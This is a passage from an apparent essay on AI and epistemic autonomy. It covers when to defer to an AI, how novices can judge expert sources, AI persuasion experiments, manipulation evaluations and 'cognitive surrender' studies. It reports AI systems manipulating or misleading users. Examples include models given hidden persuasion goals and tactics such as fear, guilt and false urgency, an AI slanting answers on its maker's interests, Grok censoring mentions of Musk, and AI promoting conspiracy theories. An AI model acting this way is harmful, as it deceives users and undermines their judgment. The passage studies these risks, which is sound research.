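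Overruling the AI can still improve a person's accuracy if they pick the right cases. If they overrule it on a share *f* of all questions and are right in a proportion *q* of those, they gain a correct answer on *fq* of all questions and lose one on *f*(1 − *q*). Their accuracy therefore changes by *f*(2*q* − 1), which is positive only if *q* is more than one half. Someone who overrules the AI on 5 questions in 100, with no skill at choosing which disagreements to act on, is right in 21 per cent of them, and their accuracy falls from 90 to about 87 per cent. If they were right in 60 per cent of the cases they chose, their accuracy would rise to 91 per cent, and if they were right in all of them, it would rise to 95 per cent.

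A person can be fairly sure of an answer and still be more likely wrong than right once a more reliable AI disagrees. Suppose their own evidence gives them an 80 per cent chance of being right on a question, and an AI that is right 90 per cent of the time disagrees. The chance that they are right falls to 0.8 × 0.1 divided by (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9), or about 31 per cent. It stays above one half only if their own evidence makes them more likely to be right than the AI, which here means above 90 per cent. This assumes they are as accurate as they think they are.

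This is a strong argument for adopting the AI's answer, but it does not show that people should stop forming their own. When the person and the AI agree, they are right about 95 per cent of the time (63 out of 66), but when they disagree, the AI is right only 79 per cent of the time. Seven of the AI's ten errors fall among the 34 disagreements, so a person could check most of its errors by taking only those questions, about a third of the total, to a third source. For this to work, the person must answer before seeing the AI's answer, because in experiments people often accept an AI system's wrong answer once they have seen it.

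Lange rejects AI Preemptionism for other reasons. An authority may not have considered everything a person knows, but a very good record encourages people to assume that it has. People who get their information through AI systems may also find it hard to notice when those systems go wrong. And a doctor who replaces their own reasoning with an unexplained diagnosis is left with no reasons. This last objection applies better to a system that gives a verdict on a scan without an explanation than to a chatbot, which will give reasons on request, though it can also give fluent reasons for a wrong answer.

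Lange proposes that people treat the AI's answer as one strong reason among others. They should defer by default, and withhold or revisit their deference in four situations: the question is outside the area where the AI has proved reliable, there is evidence of bias or recurring errors, a comparably reliable authority disagrees, or the person has relevant evidence that the AI plausibly did not consider. A patient who has stopped taking a tablet that is still on their medical record has evidence of this last kind. In practice, this differs from AI Preemptionism less than Lange suggests, since people would still follow the AI most of the time. The four exceptions are best understood as situations in which *q* might, but need not, be above one half. For example, if two good authorities disagree, the person has a reason to wait or ask further, but no reason to think their own guess is better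 than both.

### A good average with one bad subject

So far the AI's errors have been spread evenly. Now suppose an AI is wrong on only 1 per cent of questions, but all its errors are on one subject its maker cares about, such as a proposed law that would cost the company money. If a careful user checks fifty answers at random, the chance that all fifty are correct is 0.99^50, or about 60 per cent, so the user has about a 40 per cent chance of finding an error. They would need about 300 checks to raise that chance to 95 per cent.

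Even these figures are optimistic, because they assume the user recognises every error they come across. If they recognise only half, they will find an error in fifty checks just 22 per cent of the time. A user who does find one will probably take it for an ordinary slip, since one mistake in fifty is still an excellent record.

How unreliable the AI is on the bad subject depends on how often the subject comes up. If it accounts for 2 per cent of questions, the AI is wrong on half of them, so its yes/no answers there are no better than a coin toss. By the same rule as before, a person who is right 70 per cent of the time on that subject should overrule the AI there, even though the AI is 29 points more accurate than they are overall. If the two make errors independently, the person is right in 70 per cent of their disagreements on this subject.

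An average therefore can't justify deferring to an AI on every subject. It reflects how the AI does on typical questions, which may be about spelling or spreadsheets. Ten checks on the bad subject alone would almost certainly expose the problem, but the user has to know which subject to check. Sometimes this is easy to guess, as when Grok briefly censored unflattering mentions of Elon Musk, whose company makes it. It is much harder when the subject is obscure, or when the company has an interest that the public doesn't know about.

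### How a novice can judge an expert

For Raz, an authority can bind people only if they are able to know that it is legitimate. Placani doubts that they usually can, and argues that good results may justify only acting as if the authority were legitimate. The problem goes back to Plato's *Charmides*, where Socrates asks whether someone who is not a doctor can tell a real doctor from a pretender. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, gives the modern version, in which a novice must choose between two experts who disagree, without relying on the novice's own opinion on the subject. Goldman identifies five kinds of evidence the novice could use. He had human experts in mind, and some of these kinds of evidence are more useful than others when the expert is an AI system.

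The most obvious evidence is the experts' arguments. Sometimes a novice can follow an argument step by step and see that it works, in which case it hardly matters which person or AI made it. A calculation that the user can redo is good evidence even if it came from an unreliable source. More often the novice cannot judge the premises and has to go by how well each expert argues, for instance whether one answers every objection while the other leaves several unanswered. Goldman thought this could be a reasonable sign of expertise, but warned that skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses also give quick, smooth answers. With chatbots this is very weak evidence, because they can produce a polished rebuttal to almost anything, including a correct objection.

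Novices can also ask whether other experts agree, but a second expert's agreement is evidence only if that expert is more likely to agree when the claim is true than when it is false. Goldman gives the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. A thousand followers add nothing to the guru's word, because they would have agreed whether he was right or wrong. If a yes/no claim starts at even odds and an adviser who is right 90 per cent of the time endorses it, the odds become 9 to 1 in its favour. If a second, equally accurate and fully independent adviser also endorses it, they rise to 81 to 1, but if the second adviser is a copy of the first, they stay at 9 to 1.

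Asking the same chatbot twice, or consulting two products that run on the same model, adds little independent evidence, much like polling a guru's followers. Comparing AI systems from different companies is better, though they have learned from much of the same text and may share its mistakes.

Goldman treats credentials as another form of agreement, since a degree means that established experts were satisfied with someone's training. The nearest equivalents for AI are test scores and outside evaluations, which are useful but support narrower conclusions than a degree does. A person who passes medical exams has almost always learned to do many things the exams don't cover, and we can't assume the same of an AI system. Companies also replace models frequently, sometimes under the same product name, and the new version may lack abilities the old one showed in testing.

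Evidence about interests is much easier to use. Goldman cites a study of research on new cancer drugs, which found unfavourable conclusions in 38 per cent of studies with non-profit sponsors and only 5 per cent of those with drug company sponsors. Novices can use that finding without any medical knowledge. The same holds for AI, because it is often clear what a company sells and what it would like people to believe. Knowing this helps users decide which answers to use their fifty checks on, though it doesn't establish that an answer is wrong. It is less helpful on subjects where every AI company has the same interest, such as how strictly governments should regulate AI. Goldman saw a similar problem with biases that a whole profession shares.

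Goldman thinks the best evidence of expertise is usually the expert's track record. A novice can't tell now whether a prediction of an eclipse in Santa Fe in 2130 is correct, but anyone in Santa Fe on the day will be able to. Likewise, people who can't repair an air conditioner can see whether it works after the repair. An expert who keeps getting such things right must know something the novice doesn't.

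Track records are even better evidence about AI than about people. A juror can't investigate the records of rival expert witnesses, but evaluators can put thousands of questions to a model, and ordinary users can see whether its code runs or its forecasts come true. The weakness of this evidence is that some questions never get a clear answer, such as whether a councillor was right to close a library. The same is true of many questions about relationships and values, where Sharma and colleagues found the highest risks to users' own judgment.

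### Whether thinking aims at more than the right answer

Even a novice who has found the best adviser might have a reason not to rely on it. Matheson (2022), in *Why Think for Yourself*, observes that thinking for yourself is almost never the best available way to reach the answer, so it is puzzling that it has any value for someone who loves truth. One solution is that thinking aims at understanding as well as true beliefs. Bracker and van Woudenberg (2026), in *Infringements of AI on Epistemic Autonomy*, ask whether getting an instant answer from AI is copying rather than genuine understanding.

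An answer can be passed on in a sentence, but people usually have to work to understand it. A patient who knows only that two drugs don't mix has to ask again when the doctor changes one of them. Knowing why they don't mix would often let the patient work out what to do. Similarly, a councillor who adopted an AI system's correct recommendation about a library without understanding the reasons for it would have the right policy but couldn't explain it to the people who use the library.

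A defender of deference can accept all this and still say that people should believe the AI's answer now and study the reasons later. This is a good reply, because a person can believe an answer while trying to understand it. But studying the reasons takes time, and someone who already has the answer may never do it. People therefore have to choose which answers to try to understand. The case for understanding is strongest for decisions a person will have to defend or adapt, and weak for most drug interactions. Being selective in this way also fits Bracker and van Woudenberg's suggestion that autonomy comes in degrees and includes both figuring things out and trusting others with good reason.

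In his 2022 book *Autonomous Knowledge*, the Glasgow philosopher J. Adam Carter argues that a true and justified belief is not knowledge if the person did not come by it autonomously (Tweedt, in a review also titled *Autonomous Knowledge*). Suppose Ann and Beth both believe that Tiro was Cicero's scribe. Ann read it in a book, but scientists brainwashed Beth into believing it, so on this view only Ann knows it. Carter also claims that this autonomy condition is separate from every other epistemic condition on knowledge. Sylvan, in *On the Autonomy of (Some) Knowledge*, calls this claim the "bold new idea in the book".

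Carter holds that a belief is not autonomous if the person acquired it in a way that bypassed their cognitive abilities and left them unable to shed it easily. Tweedt objects that the second condition makes too many beliefs count as autonomous. A device could implant beliefs and also make the person drop them whenever they met good counterevidence, and Carter himself denies that such beliefs are autonomous.

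Ordinary deference to a chatbot passes Carter's test. Someone who has reason to trust the system, reads its answer and would change their mind on seeing better evidence is much more like Ann than Beth. Carter (2017), in *Intellectual autonomy, epistemic dependence and cognitive enhancement*, also argues that intellectually autonomous people must rely on others and on technology, but not so much that they lose the capacity to direct their own thinking. People who lose that capacity may know a great deal and still be unable to decide what to look into next. Carter and Levy go further in their book *How We Govern Our Minds Through Others* (October 2026), holding that any autonomy worth valuing requires dependence on other people and on tools. On this view, people can accept an AI's answers and still govern themselves as long as they choose their own questions.

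### Koralus's proposal

Philipp Koralus, a philosopher of AI at Oxford, thinks AI systems could help people reach their own judgments instead of supplying judgments to defer to. In a January 2026 lecture at Oxford's *Vice-Chancellor's Colloquium on AI*, he described a dilemma. People who refuse AI help will lose agency, which he defines as the ability to pursue their ends effectively. People who accept help with increasingly high-level decisions will get more done, but at some point they will have switched on a kind of "autocomplete for life", and the judgment will no longer be theirs.

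Koralus's solution is to model AI on philosophical conversation. In a good conversation, another person's questions may change my view, but the view I end up with is still mine. This suggests testing whether a judgment would stay stable under further questions, a test that Koralus's wider work on reasoning also points to. The nurse's new view about pay would pass if it held up when she asked what she would miss about her ward, or whether she would want the same for a friend. The test has an advantage over the track-record argument because it applies to questions of value, where there is no record to consult. It also takes less effort than working everything out alone, since the AI can find many of the questions.

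But a skilled questioner can steer someone by choosing which questions to ask. An assistant that wanted the nurse to care about money could ask her about her rent, her pension and what her old classmates earn. Each question would be fair, and her view would get steadier with every answer. Koralus acknowledges that sophists also raise questions and point out objections, and that no fixed sequence of questions distinguishes a philosopher from a sophist. For him, the difference lies in the aim of the conversation, which must be a joint search for truth. He also asks whether AI systems might need considerable autonomy of their own before they could have such an aim.

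That answer shifts the problem to the assistant's aim, which the user can't see. The nurse can read every question the assistant asked and still not know its aim, and giving the system more autonomy would not make that aim any easier to check. Stability under the assistant's questions is also weak evidence, as the fifty random checks were, because the questions that would unsettle her may be the ones that never come up.

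The test is more useful if some questions come from people the adviser did not choose. A colleague who knew the nurse before that year could ask why she used to turn down better-paid jobs. A library user at the council meeting could ask the councillor which people would lose most from the closure, and he would find that he didn't know.

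## AI persuasion and manipulation

Koralus worries about a questioner who can steer someone without stating a view. An AI system can also argue for a view directly, and recent experiments show that in text conversations AI changes people's political opinions more effectively than champion debaters do. Whether this weakens people's control over their own thinking depends on how the AI persuades them. Most philosophers think people keep control when they change their minds for good reasons and lose some of it when someone exploits their weaknesses, but AI's main method of persuasion fits neither case well.

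### Giving reasons and exploiting weaknesses

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decisions by exploiting weaknesses in how that person decides. Rational persuasion, by contrast, openly offers people reasons they can evaluate. The paper applies this definition to nudges, which are small changes to the setting in which people choose. A nutrition label is not manipulative, since it gives shoppers something to consider, but a cafeteria that puts healthier food at eye level plausibly is, because it relies on a bias diners don't notice. The benefit may still justify it.

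This definition leaves out some familiar cases. People usually notice nagging, guilt trips and peer pressure, yet most of us call them manipulative (*The Ethics of Manipulation*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018). The philosopher Robert Noggle tries to cover both hidden and noticeable manipulation with his Mistake Account, in which a manipulator influences the target by getting them to make a mistake. The mistake may be a faulty state of mind, like the groundless jealousy that Iago stirs up in *Othello*, or a choice against one's own better judgment, as when teenagers pressure a friend into smoking. Michael Klenk instead defines manipulators by their attitude, as people who don't care whether their method shows the target any reason to do what they want.

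El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), most of whom work at Google DeepMind, adapt these ideas to AI-generated text in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*. They class persuasive output as rational if it relies on relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. They class it as manipulative if it exploits biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresents information, in ways likely to damage the person's decision-making. They admit that the distinction is hard to sustain in practice. For example, a fitness coach may cite proven health benefits and shame a client about their body in the same session.

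El-Sayed and colleagues also distinguish process harm from outcome harm. Process harm is the damage that manipulation does to a person's autonomy, whatever happens afterwards. Outcome harm comes from the resulting belief or action. Rational persuasion does no process harm but can still cause outcome harm, for instance if an AI system gives someone sound reasons to eat more healthily and they develop an eating disorder. They concentrate on process because outcomes vary so much between people. Advice to count calories may help one user and harm another who is already underweight. The EU's ban on manipulative AI, by contrast, applies only where the manipulation causes or is likely to cause significant harm.

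*Autonomy and online manipulation*, a reply to Susser and colleagues, argues that a person can be manipulated and still be fully autonomous, so a loss of autonomy has to be shown separately. This seems right about people's lives as a whole, since a diner whom the cafeteria steers towards a salad still runs her own life. It is less convincing about a single decision, because a person whose reasoning is bypassed loses control over that decision, even if nothing else is affected.

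### What makes an AI system persuasive

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (*Science*, December 2025), is the largest study of AI persuasion. In three experiments, 76,977 UK adults talked with one of 19 AI models, which tried to persuade them of one of 707 political positions. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after, and the researchers compared their final ratings with those of a control group who had no persuasive conversation. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average and were 41 to 52 per cent more persuasive than a 200-word message written by the same model.

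Bigger models were only modestly more persuasive, though many people expected a much larger difference. Training a model with ten times as much computation added about 1.6 points to its persuasive effect, while leading models moved people by 10.6 points. Post-training, the further training that shapes a model's behaviour after it has learned from a large body of text, mattered more. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o that differed only in post-training were 3.5 points apart, more than the researchers would expect from a hundredfold increase in computation.

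The researchers also did their own post-training, in which they trained a second model to predict how far a reply would shift someone's opinion. At each turn, the first model wrote at least 12 candidate replies, and the researchers sent the one with the highest prediction. This raised the effect of a small, freely available model from about 6 points to about 9, matching a much larger commercial model. The same method added only 0.6 points to leading commercial models. The finding is still worrying because anyone with modest resources can adapt a small model without the safeguards that large companies build in.

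Instructions to the model also had a sizeable effect. Of eight persuasion strategies tested, including telling stories and appealing to the listener's moral values, the most effective was providing facts and evidence. Telling the model to do this moved people 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for telling it to be as persuasive as possible.

Personalisation added just 0.4 points on average, even though some models had the participant's initial opinion, their reasons for it and nine details such as age and party. This weakens the common fear that AI will persuade people by tailoring its arguments to their psychology. It doesn't remove the fear, because the nurse's assistant learned far more in a year than a model could from nine details and one conversation. El-Sayed and colleagues also note that personal information can make manipulative tactics more effective, for example by revealing which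 people are anxious and therefore easier to frighten.

Most of the persuasive methods led models to make more factual claims, and each extra claim was associated with another 0.3 points of persuasion on average. But the methods that worked best also tended to make models less accurate. Across the whole study, fact-checking rated 81 per cent of claims as accurate. Hackenburg and colleagues report that when they told the newer version of GPT-4o to argue from information, the share of accurate claims fell from 78 to 62 per cent. They estimate that a system combining the most persuasive features would move people by 15.9 points and make about 22 claims per conversation, 30 per cent of them inaccurate.

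One model told to use made-up information made slightly more false claims but was no more persuasive, so the trade-off between persuasiveness and accuracy doesn't mean that lies persuade better than facts. More likely, a model pushed to produce more claims produces worse ones. The trade-off isn't inevitable, because training models to imitate successful conversations made them more accurate without changing how persuasive they were. The danger is training that rewards only influence over users, since accuracy can fall without affecting the score.

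### AI against expert persuaders

These experiments compared AI systems with one another. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compares them with skilled people in four more experiments, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 listeners. In three of them, listeners rated their agreement with one of ten UK policy positions before and after a text conversation with an AI system or a person, without being told which. A typical conversation took 14 minutes, and a control group chatted with an AI system about something non-political.

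The study was designed to give the humans a fair chance. Its 56 debaters had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters chose the ten positions, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. All the human groups argued the same positions.

| Human persuaders | Number | Experience or preparation | Points by which they moved listeners | AI's lead in points |
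|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in an online persuasion tournament | 87 | About 13 earlier conversations | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | Typically about 10,000 career conversations | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | Research and about five practice conversations | 8.3 | 4.6 |

No individual human did better than the AI average. Among listeners who began by opposing the position, 48 per cent of those who talked with an AI system ended up supporting it, compared with 24 to 34 per cent for the human groups.

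In the fourth experiment, listeners could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking with an AI system or with a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. Compared with the control group, the AI system raised the average gift by 21 pence and the canvassers raised it by 7 pence. Maier and colleagues had earlier found that advice from a chatbot made no difference to donations. The two results are compatible because helping someone decide about a donation is a different task from following instructions to raise money.

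The effects had largely faded when the researchers contacted listeners again in September 2026, typically ten months after their conversation. Among the 2,782 who answered from the three opinion experiments, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and that of human persuaders from 7.3 to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. The effect on donations had also disappeared. These effects came from a single conversation, and nobody knows whether those of repeated conversations, which daily chatbot users have, would add up. The results may also not carry over to other settings, because the researchers paid the listeners to take part, and few people may want to spend 14 minutes arguing with an AI system about policy outside a survey.

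### Two attempts to close the gap

In the second experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues tried to close the gap by training the debaters. Forty-three of them came back for two four-hour coaching sessions with the AI that had beaten them. They could practise against it, read its instructions, see how far each of their past conversations had shifted the listener, and look up what the AI would have said at any point.

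The coached debaters wrote longer messages and made 54 per cent more checkable claims. AI's lead shrank from 6.0 points to 4.1. (The 6.0 compares the debaters only with the AI results from their own experiment, while the 4.6 in the table uses AI results from all three experiments.) But the debaters' own effect rose by only 1.0 point, which could easily be chance, so there is no firm evidence that the coaching worked.

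The other attempt limited the AI instead. Debaters took a minute and a half to write a message of about 54 words, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. Holding the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed cut its lead over the coached debaters from 4.1 points to zero, and its checkable claims from 37 per conversation to about 12. Listeners rated its arguments as weaker and felt they had learned less, while their ratings of how well it understood them fell only about half as much. This is strong evidence that the AI's advantage came from how much it could say rather than from a deeper skill at reading people.

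The experiment doesn't show whether training could make people harder to sway, because it coached debaters to change other people's minds and did not coach listeners to question what they heard. The speed limit does show that a change to the AI can reduce its influence without any change in people's abilities. But even the slowed-down AI changed listeners' opinions as much as some of the best debaters in the world did, and smaller shifts in opinion don't prove that listeners thought more carefully.

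### Counting manipulative tactics

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) tried to measure process harm and outcome harm separately. Google DeepMind researchers tested the company's Gemini 3 Pro model on 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India, who made choices about public policy, investments or food supplements.

About a third of the participants read cards with one-sided information. The rest talked with an AI model that had a hidden goal of moving them towards one option. In one version, the model had instructions to use specific manipulative tactics, including appeals to fear and guilt, false promises and false urgency. In the other, it had only the goal and an instruction not to deceive. Afterwards, participants gave their opinion again and could act on it, for example by signing a petition or investing part of their bonus. The petition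 and the investment weren't real, which participants learned only at the end.

The researchers counted manipulative tactics only in the policy conversations. At least one appeared in 30.3 per cent of the model's replies when its instructions called for them and in 8.8 per cent when they didn't. Yet the two versions were about equally successful at changing beliefs and prompting action on policy. In finance, the instructions to manipulate made the model better at strengthening opinions people already held, but no better at reversing opinions or getting people to invest. In health, they led to more reversals. How often a model uses manipulative tactics is therefore a poor guide to how many people's beliefs it changes.

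One reason may be that the tactics have opposite effects. Participants' beliefs changed less in conversations where the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more in those where it maligned other groups or sowed doubt about the participant's surroundings. Perhaps people recognise a guilt trip and resist it. But these are only correlations, and the model could have turned to fear because someone was already resisting.

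Ordinary argument may also have caused most of the changes of mind in both versions. Akbulut and colleagues call their measure "persuasive efficacy" because it includes changes of mind caused by good reasons as well as by manipulative tactics. If facts account for most of the change, as in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, extra guilt trips would add little.

The results also varied by place and subject. People in India differed from people in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons, and a company that tested its system only in the West would have missed these differences. Compared with the cards, AI did best in finance and worst in health, though the health cards were unusually persuasive.

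These findings weaken one of El-Sayed and colleagues' reasons for focusing on process, which was that stopping manipulation would also prevent many bad outcomes. A regulator can't use a count of tactics to determine how many people changed their minds, or a measure of changed minds to determine how many of the changes were due to manipulation.

### When there are too many reasons to check

If quantity of information explains much of AI's persuasive power, the standard definitions of manipulation don't cover much of that power. Giving people relevant facts is the textbook case of rational persuasion. By DeepMind's definitions, a system that makes 37 true and relevant claims does no process harm. False claims are manipulative because they misrepresent information, but the method's power doesn't come from them. The influence also isn't hidden in Susser and colleagues' sense, since someone who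 argues for a policy for a quarter of an hour is plainly trying to persuade.

There is still a good case that this kind of persuasion keeps people from scrutinizing it. Thirty-seven claims in 14 minutes is one every 23 seconds, and looking up a single claim can take longer than that. The listeners in Hackenburg and colleagues' 2026 experiments seemed largely unable to tell which claims were accurate. Their sense that their partner had made things up barely correlated with the number of inaccurate claims (0.05, where 1 would be a perfect match). True and false claims had about the same association with changes of opinion, and with the feeling of having learned a lot. Rational persuasion is supposed to offer reasons that people can evaluate, but these reasons had their effect whether or not they were good.

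El-Sayed and colleagues say that arguing in technical language the audience can't understand is manipulation disguised as rational persuasion. A flood of claims could work the same way, even though each sentence is clear, because nobody could weigh them all in the time available.

People often accept claims they can't check, and this is reasonable when they have grounds for trusting the source. Someone who trusts an encyclopaedia will believe its few errors as readily as its facts, without any failure of reasoning. A defender of AI persuasion can reply with this point, but these listeners had almost no grounds for trust, since they didn't even know whether they were talking to a human.

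The experiments don't settle why the number of claims matters. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest three possible explanations. First, each claim might add a little support. Second, a longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that a particular listener finds convincing. Both are compatible with rational persuasion. Third, listeners might treat the sheer number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong. Exploiting that mental shortcut would make the same conversation manipulative by DeepMind's definition.

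Judging a position by how many facts its defender could produce used to be a reasonable shortcut. A person who could produce thirty facts in conversation had usually studied the subject, and people defending a weak position often ran out. An AI system can find thirty facts for almost any position and thirty more against it, so a listener can infer very little from the number. Even if every fact is true, the selection can mislead. For example, a councillor's brief on a library could contain only true sentences but leave out the most important survey.

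Klenk's account of manipulation doesn't depend on what goes on in the listener's head. On this account, a system is manipulative, even if everything it says is true, when it chooses whichever reply will shift opinion most without regard to whether that reply gives a good reason. Critics could object that this condemns a good deal of ordinary political campaigning, which also repeats whatever works, but that conclusion may be worth accepting. Whichever definition is best, the listeners fall short on competence because they can't weigh the reasons in front of them.

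### Dialogues that weaken conspiracy beliefs

The same ability to produce relevant facts quickly can help people correct false beliefs. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), 2,190 people who believed a conspiracy theory discussed it with OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. Participants described the theory and the evidence that convinced them, and the model responded to that evidence. Belief fell by about 20 per cent on average and was still lower two months later. According to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*, a professional fact-checker rated 99.2 per cent of the model's claims true and none false.

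The finding that conversations with AI reduce belief in conspiracy theories is surprising because many psychologists thought that these beliefs meet emotional needs and so are hard to change with evidence. Costello and colleagues suggest that earlier attempts failed because the evidence wasn't compelling or specific enough. Few people know enough about, say, the moon landings to answer every point a believer raises, but an AI system can. Later experiments support the idea that the facts matter more than who delivers them. *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, an experiment with 955 people, found that the conversations also worked when participants thought they were talking to a human.

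Conversations with AI can reduce belief even in conspiracy theories that have only just appeared. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* describes an experiment with 789 US adults in the days after the July 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump. Some Democrats thought the attack was staged, and some Republicans thought it was an inside job. A five-turn conversation with an AI reduced these beliefs by 0.38 standard deviations, compared with reading a fact sheet or chatting about something else.

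This success has limits. Robbie Sutton, a psychologist at the University of Kent, told Science News in *Talking to a chatbot may weaken someone’s belief in conspiracy theories* that the needs behind conspiracy beliefs remain, and most participants still believed the theory afterwards. But for cognitive autonomy, these dialogues look much better than the political ones. Participants gave their own reasons for the belief, the AI addressed those reasons, and nearly everything it said was true. They would probably stand by the change if they knew how it happened.

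Conversations with AI can also spread conspiracy theories. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) found that people have no special resistance to an AI system that argues for falsehoods. The truth did have some advantages. Debunking produced more large changes in belief, a later correction could undo the damage from misleading conversations, and those conversations had little effect on the mock social media posts that participants wrote. Still, nothing in the conversation itself reliably protected people from being misled.

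In politics, the alternative to AI persuasion is often a misleading campaign. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that AI could leave voters better informed if it is more accurate than the advocacy it replaces. In their 2026 experiments, some models were more accurate than the human persuaders and others far less so. Listeners couldn't tell the difference, so how much they benefited depended on which model they got.

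Costello, Pelrine and colleagues found that instructing the model to provide only accurate information sharply reduced its ability to promote conspiracy theories, and one newer model, GPT-5.2, refused to promote them almost every time. This instruction works without listeners getting any better at spotting falsehoods, but it leaves them relying on whoever writes the instructions, and a campaign that wanted to mislead them could omit it.

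## Reliance on AI, loss of skill and shared knowledge

People can lose control over their thinking even when nobody is trying to take it. Someone accepts an AI system's answers without checking them because checking takes effort and the answers are usually fine. After a few years they may no longer be able to check, and if most people do the same, there may be few people left who can check for them. There is good evidence that people accept wrong answers from AI in single decisions, mixed evidence that relying on it causes lasting loss of skill, and mostly theoretical arguments that whole societies lose knowledge this way.

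### Accepting wrong answers

Shaw and Nave (2026), the Wharton researchers who coined the term cognitive surrender, tested for it in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*. They ran three preregistered experiments in which 1,372 people gave 9,593 answers. The experiments used puzzles whose obvious answer is wrong. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five.

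Most participants had a chatbot beside each puzzle, running on OpenAI's GPT-4o, and could choose whether to use it. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to some puzzles and the obvious but wrong answer to others, with a short explanation for each. In the third experiment, some participants also earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned immediately whether each of their answers was right.

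| Percentage of puzzles solved | No chatbot | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 45.8 | 71.0 | 31.5 |
| Third experiment, no pay or feedback | 42.4 | 68.5 | 30.7 |
| Third experiment, pay and feedback | 64.2 | 81.0 | 45.5 |

In the first experiment, participants consulted the chatbot on just over half the puzzles. When they did, they gave its answer 93 per cent of the time if it was right and 80 per cent of the time if it was wrong. Having the chatbot also raised their average confidence from 65 to 77 out of 100, and participants given more wrong answers were not significantly less confident.

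The table understates the effect of asking for help, because it includes puzzles on which people left the chatbot closed. If an unopened chatbot had no effect on accuracy, its wrong answers lowered accuracy by about 27 percentage points on the puzzles where people consulted it (the 14.3-point fall divided by the 53 per cent of puzzles on which they did).

The 80 per cent figure, however, probably overstates how often people surrendered. The chatbot's wrong answer was the one that comes to mind anyway, so some participants would have given it without help. Others may have checked the answer and made a mistake. Shaw and Nave count everyone who followed a wrong answer as having surrendered, which gives a rate of 73 per cent across the three experiments. People rejected the wrong answer and solved the puzzle in 20 per cent of cases, and rejected it but still got the puzzle wrong in 7 per cent.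 The comparison with people who had no chatbot is better evidence, since it doesn't depend on guessing what anyone was thinking.

A few seconds of arithmetic would have exposed most of the chatbot's errors, but many participants who could do the arithmetic didn't do it because they didn't notice that they needed to check. Their deference could still be defended as sensible, since chatbots normally solve such puzzles and nobody had warned the participants that this one would be wrong about half the time. Shaw and Nave agree that surrender isn't always irrational.

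Time pressure lowered people's scores but barely changed how much those scores depended on the chatbot's accuracy. In the second experiment, some participants had 30 seconds per puzzle. Without the chatbot, they solved 33 per cent, compared with 47 per cent for people with unlimited time. Among participants who used the chatbot at least twice, those with 30 seconds solved 71 per cent when it was right and 12 per cent when it was wrong, while those with unlimited time solved 80 and 20 per cent. The gap was about 60 percentage points in both groups.

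Pay and feedback made people better at telling right advice from wrong. People rejected wrong advice 42 per cent of the time, up from 20 per cent, and followed right advice slightly more often. Pay and feedback also improved everyone's answers, but did not reduce the harm from a wrong chatbot. In the table, people did about 12 points worse with a wrong chatbot than with none when they had no pay or feedback, and about 19 points worse when they had both. This comparison is rough because each person solved only one puzzle without the chatbot. Outside a laboratory, people seldom learn within seconds whether advice about a quarrel or a vote was good.

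Participants who trusted AI more were more likely to follow it when it was wrong. Those who scored higher on a short reasoning test, or who said they enjoyed thinking hard, were less likely to, though they were not immune.

### Losing the habit of saying "I don't know"

Shaw and Nave's participants had to give an answer, but those in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) could decline. In five experiments, the researchers asked 3,132 people about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*. They chose details that the AI system they used would almost always get wrong, so that relying on it could not count as sensible delegation.

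In the first experiment, people declined to answer 36 per cent of the time without AI and 6 per cent of the time when they could consult it. In a replication, the rates were 44 and 3 per cent. Across the conditions without payment, people with AI gave more answers but were right only 9 per cent of the time, compared with 28 per cent for those without it. Some people must therefore have given the AI's wrong answer in place of a correct one they already had or would have reached. Confidence rose from 30 to 76 out of 100 in the experiment that measured it.

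When AI advice appeared automatically, as AI summaries now do in search engines, people declined to answer only 1 per cent of unpaid questions, compared with 35 per cent without the advice. Winning ten cents for a right answer and losing ten for a wrong one made people seek and follow AI advice less. In the third round of experiments, reminders of these stakes raised refusals from 2 to 8 per cent with AI and from 32 to 41 per cent without it. Marcoccia and colleagues conclude that AI changes people's willingness to hold back an answer, not their ability to.

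The questions and stakes were trivial, and the AI was designed to be almost always wrong. With a reliable system, giving more answers would often be an improvement. But people usually turn to a second source because they admit they don't know something, and a fluent answer can remove that reason to ask a colleague or open a book.

### People who ask to be told

Sharma and colleagues sorted 1.5 million Claude conversations from ordinary use, where people ask their own questions instead of the ones researchers choose for experiments. Severe cases were rare, and they differed depending on whether the risk was to the user's beliefs, values or actions.

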